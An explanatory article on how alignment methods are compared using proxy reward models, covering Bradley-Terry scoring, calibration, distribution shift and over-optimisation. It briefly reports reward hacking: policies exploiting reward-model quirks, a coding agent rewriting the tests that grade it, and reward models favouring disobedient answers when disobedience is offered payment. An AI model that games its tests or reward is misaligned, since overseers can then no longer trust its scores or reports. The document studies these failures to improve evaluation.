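# Evaluating alignment methods on unfamiliar prompts with proxy reward models, and where these differ from human annotators

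## How a reward model is used to score alignment methods

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. That skill alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers use alignment methods, which train the model further or steer it as it generates, towards responses that people prefer. The result is called a policy, a reinforcement learning term for a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Researchers have proposed well over a dozen alignment methods, and developers choosing among them need to know which yields better responses.

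People can judge which alignment method gives better responses by reading them, but this is slow and expensive, so many comparisons rely on a proxy evaluator. Often the proxy is a reward model, trained on earlier human choices to score each response. Sometimes it is a general language model instructed to pick the better of two responses. These comparisons are least certain on prompts unlike the training data, because both the policy and the proxy may do badly there.

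### Four common alignment methods

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest alignment method. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) used about 13,000 prompts at this stage to train InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from the fine-tuned model. Annotators compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the policy so that its newly generated responses score higher. The classic optimiser, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises the reward minus a penalty, a coefficient β times the KL divergence between the new policy and the starting one. KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the distribution over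 responses has moved. The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution to the penalised problem, in which the best policy's probability for each response is the starting policy's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r gives β times the log of the ratio of the best policy's probability to the starting policy's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. DPO substitutes this expression for the reward in the usual preference loss and trains the policy directly on the human comparisons.

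Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This too counts as a new policy, since the distribution of returned responses differs from the original. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) cites an upper bound of log n − (n − 1)/n on the new policy's KL divergence from the original, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16.

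### Training a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a linear head, a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues added a randomly initialised head to a model they had already fine-tuned to write summaries. The design has changed little since. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) is a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear head, trained for one pass over a set of human comparisons.

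The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labeled with the response the annotator preferred. These pairs can also come from rankings of several responses. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

To connect scores with choices, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses to a prompt have scores r1 and r2, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

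σ(r1 − r2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2)).

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives.

Suppose a reward model gives one response 2.0 and another 1.0. The gap is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is 0.73, so the model predicts that annotators will prefer the first response 73% of the time. If the annotator preferred the first response, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the annotator preferred the second, the pair adds 1.31, and training pushes the two scores towards each other and eventually past each other. A gap of 2.0 corresponds to 88%. A gap of 0.1 corresponds to 52.5%, which is close to even odds and matters when interpreting a paper that reports one method beating another by a tenth of a point on this kind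 of model.

Giving every response one number also forces preferences into a consistent order. If people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three results. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation. Some newer reward models also do not use a scalar head. The generative reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) first write a critique of the response and then derive a score from it. Such models can give richer feedback but usually take longer to run, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

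### Why the scores have no zero

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to the scores of both responses to a prompt changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss, and the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and note that equivalent functions imply the same preferences. The training data cannot distinguish between equivalent functions. A score of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and an average of 2.3 on one reward model does not show that a policy is better than one that averages 1.1 on another.

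Recentring gives reward model scores a conventional zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their annotators' demonstrations. A positive average then means "better than the human examples, according to this reward model". A single overall shift does not remove offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. It also does not change the spread, so one model's scores may range over two points and another's over twenty. To show several models side by side, Eisenstein and colleagues also divided by the standard deviation. Reward models trained on absolute ratings, such as helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, do not have an arbitrary zero, because the ratings fix it.

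In *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), the per-prompt offsets evidently held some information about which prompts had received good answers, although a pairwise loss does not require it. The paper subtracted from each score the average score of separately generated responses to the same prompt, which leaves the ranking within each prompt unchanged. It then pooled the responses to all prompts and kept the top 30%. On HelpSteer, a set of human-rated responses, the subtraction lowered the mean rating of the kept responses for all six open reward models in the main analysis, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a five-level scale.

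Alignment methods can be compared by the difference between their policies' average rewards. Any per-prompt offset in the reward cancels in this difference only if both policies answer the same prompts, because the offset then enters both averages equally.

### An evaluation, step by step

*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the whole procedure. It compares several alignment methods applied to Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

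The first step in an evaluation is to choose prompts, which should not overlap with the training set. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 held-out prompts from LMSYS-1M, which also supplied their training prompts, and 805 from AlpacaEval, a public benchmark. Ouyang and colleagues separated their sets more strictly, dividing prompts by customer so that no customer's prompts appeared in both sets.

Each policy then generates a response to every prompt. The settings that control randomness in generation matter here, since a policy can look better or worse under different ones. The reward model reads each prompt together with its response and returns a score. What remains is to summarise several thousand scores, and papers mostly do this in one of two ways:

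- Mean reward is the average score over all prompts.
- Win rate is the share of prompts on which the policy's response scores higher than a reference policy's response to the same prompt. Sun and colleagues used the SFT model as the reference, so that model's own win rate is 50% by definition.

Mean reward and win rate can disagree because the mean depends on the size of each difference in reward, while the win rate depends only on its sign. A policy that beats the reference by 0.2 on nine prompts and loses by 3.0 on the tenth has a win rate of 90%, but its mean reward is 0.12 below the reference's. The mean is more informative if the tenth response scored low because it gave dangerous medical advice, but the win rate is more informative if the reward model scored the response wrongly because of its unusual format.

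The 70B results on AlpacaEval show the same thing. DPO and RLOO, an online method related to PPO but simpler, had nearly equal mean rewards (5.926 and 5.924) but win rates of 82.2% and 76.1%. An offline variant of the researchers' own method had a lower mean reward than RLOO (5.910) but a higher win rate (80.9%), so the ranking of these two methods depends on whether they are compared by mean reward or win rate. RLOO must have gained more where it won or lost less where it lost. These gaps are uncertain because Sun and colleagues trained each 70B policy only once, and with 805 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a 76% win rate a margin of error of about three percentage points.

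Their 8B results illustrate the trouble with comparing scores across prompt sets. KTO in the table is another offline method.

| 8B policy | Mean reward, LMSYS | Mean reward, AlpacaEval | Gain over SFT, LMSYS | Gain over SFT, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.284 | 5.383 | – | – |
| DPO | 5.503 | 5.600 | 0.219 | 0.217 |
| KTO | 5.453 | 5.509 | 0.169 | 0.126 |

The generalisation gap is performance on familiar prompts minus performance on unfamiliar ones. In raw scores, it is negative for all three policies. This is more likely because this reward model tends to give higher scores on AlpacaEval prompts, whichever model responds, than because the policies improved outside their training distribution. When DPO and KTO are compared with the SFT model on the same prompts, DPO keeps its full gain on unfamiliar prompts and KTO loses about a quarter of its gain. Subtracting the SFT model's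 scores also removes any decline common to all three policies, since the SFT model faces the same change of prompts.

### Who does the scoring

Papers often write "the reward" or "the judge" as if it were plain whose score they mean. Four different evaluators go by these names.

The training reward model is the one a policy was optimised against. Its score shows whether the optimisation worked, but it is poor evidence of quality, because the policy has been pushed towards whatever that model rates highly, including its mistakes. Past some point, the score can rise while quality falls. Sun and colleagues graded their online methods with the same reward model those methods had optimised. Their reward model acts as a gold reward model, a fixed stand-in for human judgement, which suits their question of which algorithm best optimises a given judge. However, developers rarely have access to the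 true judge during training. When Sun and colleagues imitated that situation by training a new reward model on the preference data and optimising against it, the best 70B online method's win rate on LMSYS prompts dropped from 85.7% to 52.9%. A reward model can also influence supervised fine-tuning. For example, Ouyang and colleagues chose their final SFT model by its reward-model score.

Using a separate reward model for evaluation avoids scoring a policy with the model that trained it, but how separate the two are varies considerably. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against small reward models and scored them with a larger one trained on the same comparisons, and they warned that its errors might be correlated with those of the small ones. They also found that reward models gave a response higher scores when they came from the same pretraining run as the reward model that had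 selected it. Some work on image generation separates training and evaluation more sharply. In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (2026), the training reward measured whether the requested text was legible in the image, while the held-out evaluators, used only at test time, were of other kinds. An independent reward model can still be inaccurate. On the same 195 pairs of coding responses in *DualEval* (2026), one reward model picked the human-preferred response 73.9% of the time and another 57.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

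An LLM judge is a general language model that is given a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. It needs no preference training and has no fixed scale of scores. Because the order of the responses can affect the verdict, Eisenstein and colleagues ran their judge on both orders, drew eight verdicts for each, and took the majority. Judges and reward models sometimes disagree about a method. In *VC-Soup* (2026), for example, one baseline had competitive reward-model scores but low win rates under GPT-4. The researchers suspected that this baseline exploits quirks of the reward model, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

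Human annotators make the choices that the other three evaluators are meant to predict. In the InstructGPT study, their preferences were the main measure, and the reward model was used to train and select models. Many later papers use people only as a spot check. In the image-generation study just mentioned, the human evaluation covered 30 prompts and had only one annotator, who was one of the researchers. The section "Human annotators as the standard of comparison" discusses how far human ratings deserve to be the standard.

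Even when human annotators and LLM judges agree on which model is better, their win rates may not be comparable. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a trained policy won 63.3% of comparisons against its base model and tied 23.3%, by majority vote of four LLM judges. By human majority vote, it won 50.7% and lost 8.7%, which leaves about 41% ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the results are 75% and 71%, so most of the gap arose because the annotators called more ties. Scalar scores are almost never equal, so a reward model will almost never produce a tie unless the researcher sets a threshold for one.

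For these reasons, some researchers draw stronger conclusions from changes in a proxy's scores than from the scores themselves. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), the three researchers rated 150 responses themselves and found that their LLM judge's ranking agreed with theirs about as closely as they agreed with each other (rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.82). However, the judge rated some kinds of response as less harmful than they did. They used it to follow trends during training, not to state how harmful a model was.

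### Out-of-distribution for whom?

A prompt is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as a given set of training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source. Both terms depend on whose training data is meant. A response can also be unfamiliar, even when the prompt is familiar.

| | For the policy | For the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The test prompts come from a source that its training did not draw on | The test prompts come from a source that its preference comparisons did not draw on |
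| Responses | Its training responses differ from those it would write itself | The policies under test write in ways that its training pairs did not include |

Stiennon and colleagues trained policies on Reddit posts and then had them summarise news articles. The articles were new to both the policies and the reward model, whose comparisons also concerned Reddit posts. However, human annotators scored the summaries, so the evaluation did not depend on the reward model. Sun and colleagues label AlpacaEval prompts out-of-distribution relative to the policies' training prompts. The label does not describe their reward model, whose training data may resemble both the AlpacaEval and LMSYS prompts, or neither.

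The case in the bottom-right cell of the table is the easiest to overlook, because alignment itself causes it. Optimisation changes how a policy writes, so the reward model has to score text unlike the pairs it was trained on, even though the prompts have not changed. Eisenstein and colleagues showed this by training 25 reward models per task that differed only in their random seeds. On familiar held-out data, the models' accuracy at predicting human preferences had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models from different pretraining runs selected different best responses from the same 16 more than half the time, on both summaries and dialogue. Some of that disagreement may reflect near-ties among similar candidates. But on the summarisation task, the models' rankings also diverged further as RLHF went on, which near-ties do not readily explain.

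Liu and colleagues find that the same two kinds of shift can affect reward models for reasoning tasks. These models can perform worse when the subject or difficulty of the questions changes, or when the solutions are in an unfamiliar format.

### Why researchers use proxies, and how two fields came to study them apart

Sun and colleagues say they used a reward model as the judge because of cost, and the size of their experiments supports this. Their 8B results cover eleven trained variants with three training runs each, which makes about 60,000 responses to score at one response per prompt on both test sets, not counting any search for good training settings. For comparison, the entire set of human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released for summarisation has 64,832 entries. A reward model can also score every checkpoint during training, and a later team that runs the same model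 on the same text will get practically the same score, which human annotators can't guarantee. Sun and colleagues found that their reward-model measures rose steadily during training, whereas scores on MT-Bench, a popular benchmark graded by an LLM judge, fluctuated too much to show a trend. The rise was steady partly because the reward model that graded the responses had also supplied the training preferences.

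Scoring text automatically is much older than RLHF. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a position paper, traces how this task came to be studied in two separate literatures. Early metrics for translation and summarisation, such as BLEU and ROUGE, counted the words that an output shared with a human reference. In the 2010s researchers used such metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning and got disfluent text that scored well. Learned metrics followed, and for a time the same tool could serve as both metric and reward. Researchers built the metric BLEURT, for example, tested it in a shared evaluation, and then tried it as a reward. RLHF, however, came from work on game playing and robotics. When researchers applied it to language models, they trained reward models on new human comparisons and made little use of the existing metrics or the preference data behind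 them.

To measure the separation, Gehrmann sampled up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted their citations by keyword. Less than 10% of all citations went from one field to the other, while almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models. Keyword matching is crude, but the pattern held from year to year.

He adds two small experiments to show the drawbacks of the separation. The first compared a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters to GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter model on the hard translation pairs of a reward-model benchmark. The metric scored clearly higher on translation into Chinese (86% against 80% and 79%) and came within a point of the best on translation into German, but it scored far lower on Chinese into English (59% against 77% and 76%). In the second, prompted language models judged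 whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. None matched a dedicated metric, but that metric had an advantage because it had been trained on judgements from the same dataset. The experiments support including specialised metrics among the baselines, but they do not show that metrics are generally better than reward models.

Gehrmann opposes merging reward-model research with metrics research. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target, and the reward model used to train a policy is such a target. He does want reward-model research to adopt the metrics field's practice of testing its evaluators at two levels. Segment-level tests measure whether an evaluator orders individual pairs of outputs correctly, while system-level tests measure whether it ranks whole systems correctly by their average scores. Success at one level does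 not ensure success at the other. Comparing alignment methods is a system-level task, but developers usually report a reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of individual pairs it orders correctly.

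## How accurately reward models judge unfamiliar prompts and responses

Developers usually measure a reward model's pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source as its training data. High accuracy on these pairs does not show how well the model will score new policies on new prompts. Researchers have therefore remeasured accuracy after changing the prompts, the responses or the whole task. Accuracy usually falls, by two percentage points in some tests and by nearly twenty in others.

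### Pairwise accuracy and calibration

Pairwise accuracy, like a win rate, depends on which response gets the higher score but not on how much higher it is. Random guessing gives 50%, and a reward model can't reach 100% where annotators disagree.

Calibration concerns the size of the gap between two responses' scores, r1 and r2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap implies a probability, σ(|r1 − r2|), that the higher-scoring response is better. This probability is the reward model's confidence, which ranges from 50% to 100%. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other level. A model that is right on only 65% of its 80%-confidence pairs is overconfident.

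Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses this into one number. The researcher sorts the pairs into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |conf_m − acc_m|,

where n_m is the number of pairs in bin m, N is the total number of pairs, conf_m is the average confidence in the bin and acc_m is the share of its pairs that the model ordered correctly. Suppose 60 pairs have an average confidence of 90% and the model gets 80% of them right, while 40 pairs have an average confidence of 60% and it gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0%, or 6%. A low ECE does not make a reward model useful, because a model that guesses and gives every pair 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

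### Changing prompts and responses separately

In an early study, *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested one reward model, built on the small language model DeBERTa, on the human comparisons of summaries released by Stiennon and colleagues. Here the prompt is the text to summarise, and the response is the summary. They machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both from English into French, German and Spanish, and averaged the results over the three languages.

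| Translated | Pairwise accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses cost 6.6 points of accuracy, and translating the prompts cost 2.0. The three languages gave nearly the same results.

Part of the reason is probably that a pairwise comparison depends only on the difference between two scores. An unfamiliar prompt that shifts both scores equally leaves that difference unchanged, but a change to the responses affects each score separately and may change the difference.

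In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced random words in the prompts, and found that even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than they expected. The reward model must have scored many summaries with little reference to the text they summarised, perhaps by how well they read. That would explain why changing the prompt had less effect than expected, but it also means the model could give a high score to a fluent summary of the wrong text.

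Testing one small model on one task is not enough to establish how reward models behave in general. Translation is also a limited substitute for new prompts, since it keeps the original request, so the results are little evidence about prompts on a new subject or of a new kind. Translation errors may have changed which of two summaries was better, in which case the human label no longer applied.

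Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) provide much broader evidence in *Reward Auditor*, which covers 26 reward models. Using chat prompts from RM-Bench, a public benchmark, they made five kinds of change to the prompts, such as typing errors or a meaningless web link, and five to the responses, such as synonyms, Markdown formatting or translation. The changes were meant to preserve which response was better. For each pair of responses, they recorded the probability that the reward model assigned to the better one before and after the change, and tested whether the average drop in this probability could be due to chance.

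In their chat results, confidence fell significantly in 41 of 130 tests of changed prompts and 66 of 130 tests of changed responses. The difference came mostly from translating responses, which lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models, and replacing words with synonyms, which lowered it in 20. Lengthening responses lowered it in only 4 models, while adding a stray web link to the prompt lowered it in 13. So the asymmetry that LeVine and colleagues found extends to newer and larger models, but it depends on the kind of change. Some of the drop in confidence may be justified, because automatic synonym replacement can make a good response worse.

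These results are also more recent evidence on languages other than English. The four models with no significant loss of confidence under translation had between 13 and 34 billion parameters. However, two general language models with 70 and 72 billion parameters lost confidence, so size alone does not explain the difference. A loss of confidence is a milder failure than a wrong choice, since the better response may still have the higher score.

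Zang and colleagues then checked whether the weakness matters in training. They took the five reward models from among the least affected and five from among the most affected, and used PPO to train two policies against each, one normally and one with the same kinds of change added. GPT-5 compared the two policies. The policy trained with the changes won less often when the reward model was more vulnerable (rank correlation −0.88). Choosing models from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, but the direction is plausible.

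### Overconfidence on slightly unfamiliar responses

Calibration also got worse when LeVine and colleagues translated the responses, which they attribute to overconfidence. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, or about 87% for the original pairs and 86% with translated responses. Confidence would then have barely changed while accuracy fell by almost seven points. With translated prompts, the same calculation gives 81%, so confidence would have fallen more than accuracy did. That would explain why calibration improved even though the model made more mistakes.

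In the random-word experiment, LeVine and colleagues found that altering a small share of the words in responses reduced accuracy faster than confidence, which made the model overconfident and worsened its calibration. When they altered most of the words, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement has little practical value, because the responses were by then close to nonsense and low confidence was appropriate. They also note that the original preference labels may not hold for such text, and that random word changes do not represent any real shift. The translated responses resembled text with about 15% of its words altered, a level at which the model was overconfident.

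A newly aligned policy writes fluent text in a somewhat different style, so its responses are probably closer to the slightly altered text than to nonsense, but none of these studies measured this. If reward models are overconfident on such responses, large score gaps between two policies are less reliable than the Bradley–Terry formula implies.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs with an energy score, a method borrowed from image and text classifiers. For a pair with scores r1 and r2, it is

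S = −log(e^r1 + e^r2).

The energy is high when both scores are low, and the method treats high energy as a sign that a pair is unlike the training data. The method needs only the two scores, so it also works with a reward model whose internals are private.

The detector was weak at distinguishing translated pairs from English ones. A randomly chosen translated pair had higher energy than a randomly chosen English one 63% of the time when only the prompts were translated, 73% when only the responses were, and 77% when both were. A useless detector would score 50%. With a threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, the detector misclassified about 71% of the other group when only the prompts or only the responses were translated, and 60% when both were.

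One possible cause is that the energy score includes the arbitrary per-prompt offset, so two equally familiar prompts can have different energies. The energy score also seems poorly suited to comparing alignment methods. Optimisation pushes a policy towards responses with high rewards, and a high reward lowers the energy, so an odd response that the reward model overrates would look familiar.

### When the task itself changes

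Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested more than changes of wording. They built 69 distribution shifts, each with a training set of instructions with better and worse responses and a test set of a different kind. Some shifts were extreme changes in subject, format or difficulty, while others tested for a specific mistake. The main model they fine-tuned as a reward model was LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta.

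Models often transferred well across the extreme shifts. One fine-tuned only to judge Python programming answers picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. On the probing shifts, however, a model trained on ordinary instructions favoured blatantly disobedient responses if the prompt offered $100 for disobeying, and accurate answers even when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, no better on the probing ones.

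Clymer and colleagues then collected 15 difficult shifts of both kinds into a benchmark and tried seven ways of adapting the model. Even the best method was close to random guessing or worse on 6 of them. The researchers chose shifts on which standard fine-tuning had done poorly, so this result doesn't estimate how often reward models fail. But it does show that success on one set of new tasks is weak evidence of success on another.

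In-distribution accuracy was also a poor predictor of generalisation. Standard fine-tuning reached 94% in-distribution, compared with 86% for the method that generalised best. But on the 15 shifts, standard fine-tuning improved on a baseline without fine-tuning by only a third as much as that method did.

That baseline picks the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one a language model predicts better. Across the test examples, the fine-tuned model agreed with this baseline 70% of the time, slightly more often than it chose the correct answer (66%). Clymer and colleagues conclude that reward models typically favour low-perplexity responses, which would help a policy that writes conventional text.

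The cause is less clear. If the model had learned low perplexity as a shortcut, it should repeat the baseline's mistakes most often after training on data where the shortcut worked well, but the correlation was only 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, but their evidence is weak.

Their pairs also differ from those in a typical comparison of alignment methods. For many datasets, ChatGPT wrote the worse response after being told to fail the task. Two competing policies seldom produce one clearly right answer and one clearly wrong one, so the good results on extreme shifts may overstate how accurately reward models would judge a typical comparison.

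Ordinary preference data give a less optimistic estimate. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others with the same broad aim. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on three helpfulness datasets after training on each dataset's own labels.

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
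|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18 points when tested on Anthropic Helpful. About 12 of those points reflect the change of training data. About 7 reflect a test set that is harder or has noisier labels, since even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% there. Le and colleagues put the average transfer loss at 5.2 points across two model families and all their datasets, which cover harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

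Larger models did not always score higher. Among Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, the one with 8 billion parameters scored 58.4% on Anthropic Helpful, while the one with 1.7 billion scored 59.4%.

Their paper is mainly about weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. The simplest version added 1.2 points to the average transfer loss, on top of 5.2 points that come from the change of dataset and occur even with the original labels. Their remedy, Representation Anchoring, penalises the model when its internal representation of a response differs from that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This cut the added loss to 0.2 points but did not remove the 5.2 points.

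Some transfer loss may not be error, because a reward model can score responses exactly as the annotators of its training data would and still disagree with another dataset's labels. HelpSteer3 has preferences from several human annotators per pair, while UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. The preferred responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues say that their experiments cannot separate the effects of prompts, responses and labelling policies.

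### Accuracy by subject

Recent comparisons with human choices show how much accuracy can vary between subjects and between reward models. *DualEval* tested two reward models on prompts from Arena, a company that ranks language models by users' votes. One is Arena's own model, which has 32 billion parameters and more than five million human preference pairs in its training data. The other is Skywork-Reward-V2, a public model with 8 billion parameters. The test left out pairs that users had called a tie.

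| Subject | Pairs | Arena's model | Skywork model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Both models did best on mathematics, where a response is often simply right or wrong. Arena's model was ahead everywhere, but the comparison favours it because the test prompts come from its makers' own platform, so its lead may reflect familiarity as well as size. The samples are small, so the Skywork model's 57.3% on coding has a margin of error of about seven points and is barely distinguishable from guessing. Arena's model scored less than three points lower on expert questions than on everyday ones, which is also too small a difference to be good evidence that it judges expert questions worse.

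*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a broader test set, with English prompts from real users in 49 scenarios and responses from 14 language models. Among the reward models tested, which date from 2024, Eurus-RM-7b ordered 82% of the helpfulness pairs and 69% of the harmlessness pairs correctly, while Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ordered 65% and 72% correctly. Which of the two is the better evaluator therefore depends on what the test prompts ask for.

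The benchmark also has a harder test, in which the reward model must score the best response above every other response in a list. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B fell from 78% on helpfulness pairs to 63% on helpfulness lists. This drop is roughly as expected, since a model that is right 78% of the time would get two independent comparisons both right 61% of the time. A reward model used to choose among many candidates is therefore likely to make more mistakes than its pairwise accuracy suggests.

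GPT-4 supplied the labels in RMB. When Zhou and colleagues had people judge 200 pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. A reward model that matches 82% of GPT-4's labels therefore does not necessarily agree with people that often.

Neither benchmark establishes which prompts were out-of-distribution for each reward model. That would require comparing the test prompts with the model's training data. Low accuracy on a subject may mean that the subject was unfamiliar, that it is difficult, or that people disagree about it.

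### New policies bring new responses

Researchers can limit unfamiliar prompts by choosing test prompts close to the evaluator's training data, but they cannot limit unfamiliar responses in a similar way, because alignment changes how a policy writes. Experiments that changed prompts and responses separately suggest that unfamiliar responses are the larger risk when prompts are only reworded. They do not show that a new subject or an unusual instruction is harmless. Studies that changed the task found some of the largest losses in accuracy, but the responses changed along with the prompts, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

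A reward model's published accuracy is measured on pairs written by whichever models the benchmark used, often older ones, and the policies under test may write quite differently. A better check is to have people compare those policies' responses to the actual evaluation prompts and count how often the reward model agrees. With 200 pairs, excluding ties, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about six points. This is precise enough to identify a reward model that is close to guessing, but not to tell two good ones apart.

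The sample should also be large enough to check each policy's responses separately. An evaluator that is accurate on average may still overrate one method's style, which can reverse the ranking of methods.

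## Over-optimisation: the proxy score rises while quality falls

In over-optimisation, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. Alignment methods favour responses with high scores, and a response can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Stronger optimisation finds more responses of both kinds. Because this selection favours overrated responses, the reward model's mistakes do more harm than they would if they fell on the policy's responses at random.

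Alignment methods differ in how hard they optimise, so a comparison may catch one method near its best and another well past it.

### Selection on noise

Suppose a proxy score equals true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Take a response that scores 2 points above average. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each supplies half of the 2 points, and such a response is only 1 point better than average. For unequal variances, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the rule

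expected quality gain = proxy gain × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error),

where V stands for variance. If the error has three times the variance of quality, the same 2 points on the proxy are worth half a point.

Best-of-n sampling illustrates this effect. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of quality and an independent error, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score then has a standard deviation of 1.41. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 16 responses scores about 2.5 points above average, but its quality is only about 1.25 points above average. A perfect evaluator would choose a response that is on average 1.77 points better than the mean. The error therefore lowers the quality of the chosen response by about half a point and makes the gain look twice as large as it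 is.

With this kind of noise, expected quality still rises with the proxy score, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. If every policy's gain shrank by the same fraction, the policies' ranking would also stay the same.

That conclusion depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than quality, proxy and quality become negatively correlated among the top proxy scores. Extreme quality is then much rarer than extreme error, so an extreme score most likely belongs to an ordinary response that the evaluator badly overrates. Under very strong selection, quality falls back towards the starting policy's average. For it to fall below that average, the errors would normally have to depend on the characteristics of the response.

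### Goodhart's law and its four cases

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) recounts how Keith Hoskin later reworded this and Marilyn Strathern popularised the familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this breakdown can happen.

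| Case | What goes wrong | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy contains error, and selection picks up error along with quality | The top-scoring response of 16 owes part of its score to luck |
| Extremal | Optimisation leaves the range in which proxy and quality went together | Longer answers were better in the training pairs, but the policy now writes far longer ones than any of those |
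| Causal | Proxy and quality have a common cause, and raising the proxy leaves that cause unchanged | Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model favours length and the policy adds words without information |
| Adversarial | An agent games the proxy | A coding agent rewrites the tests that grade its work |

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise, which a developer can correct for if they know the variances of the true quality and the noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the relationship between proxy and quality changes sharply outside the familiar range. For a reward model, that range is its training data, and optimised responses can fall outside it even when the prompts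 are familiar.

The extremal case can therefore make quality fall. In the causal case, quality may stay flat while the proxy score rises, unless the added feature is itself harmful, such as padding that hides the answer. Gao and colleagues expected causal Goodhart to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

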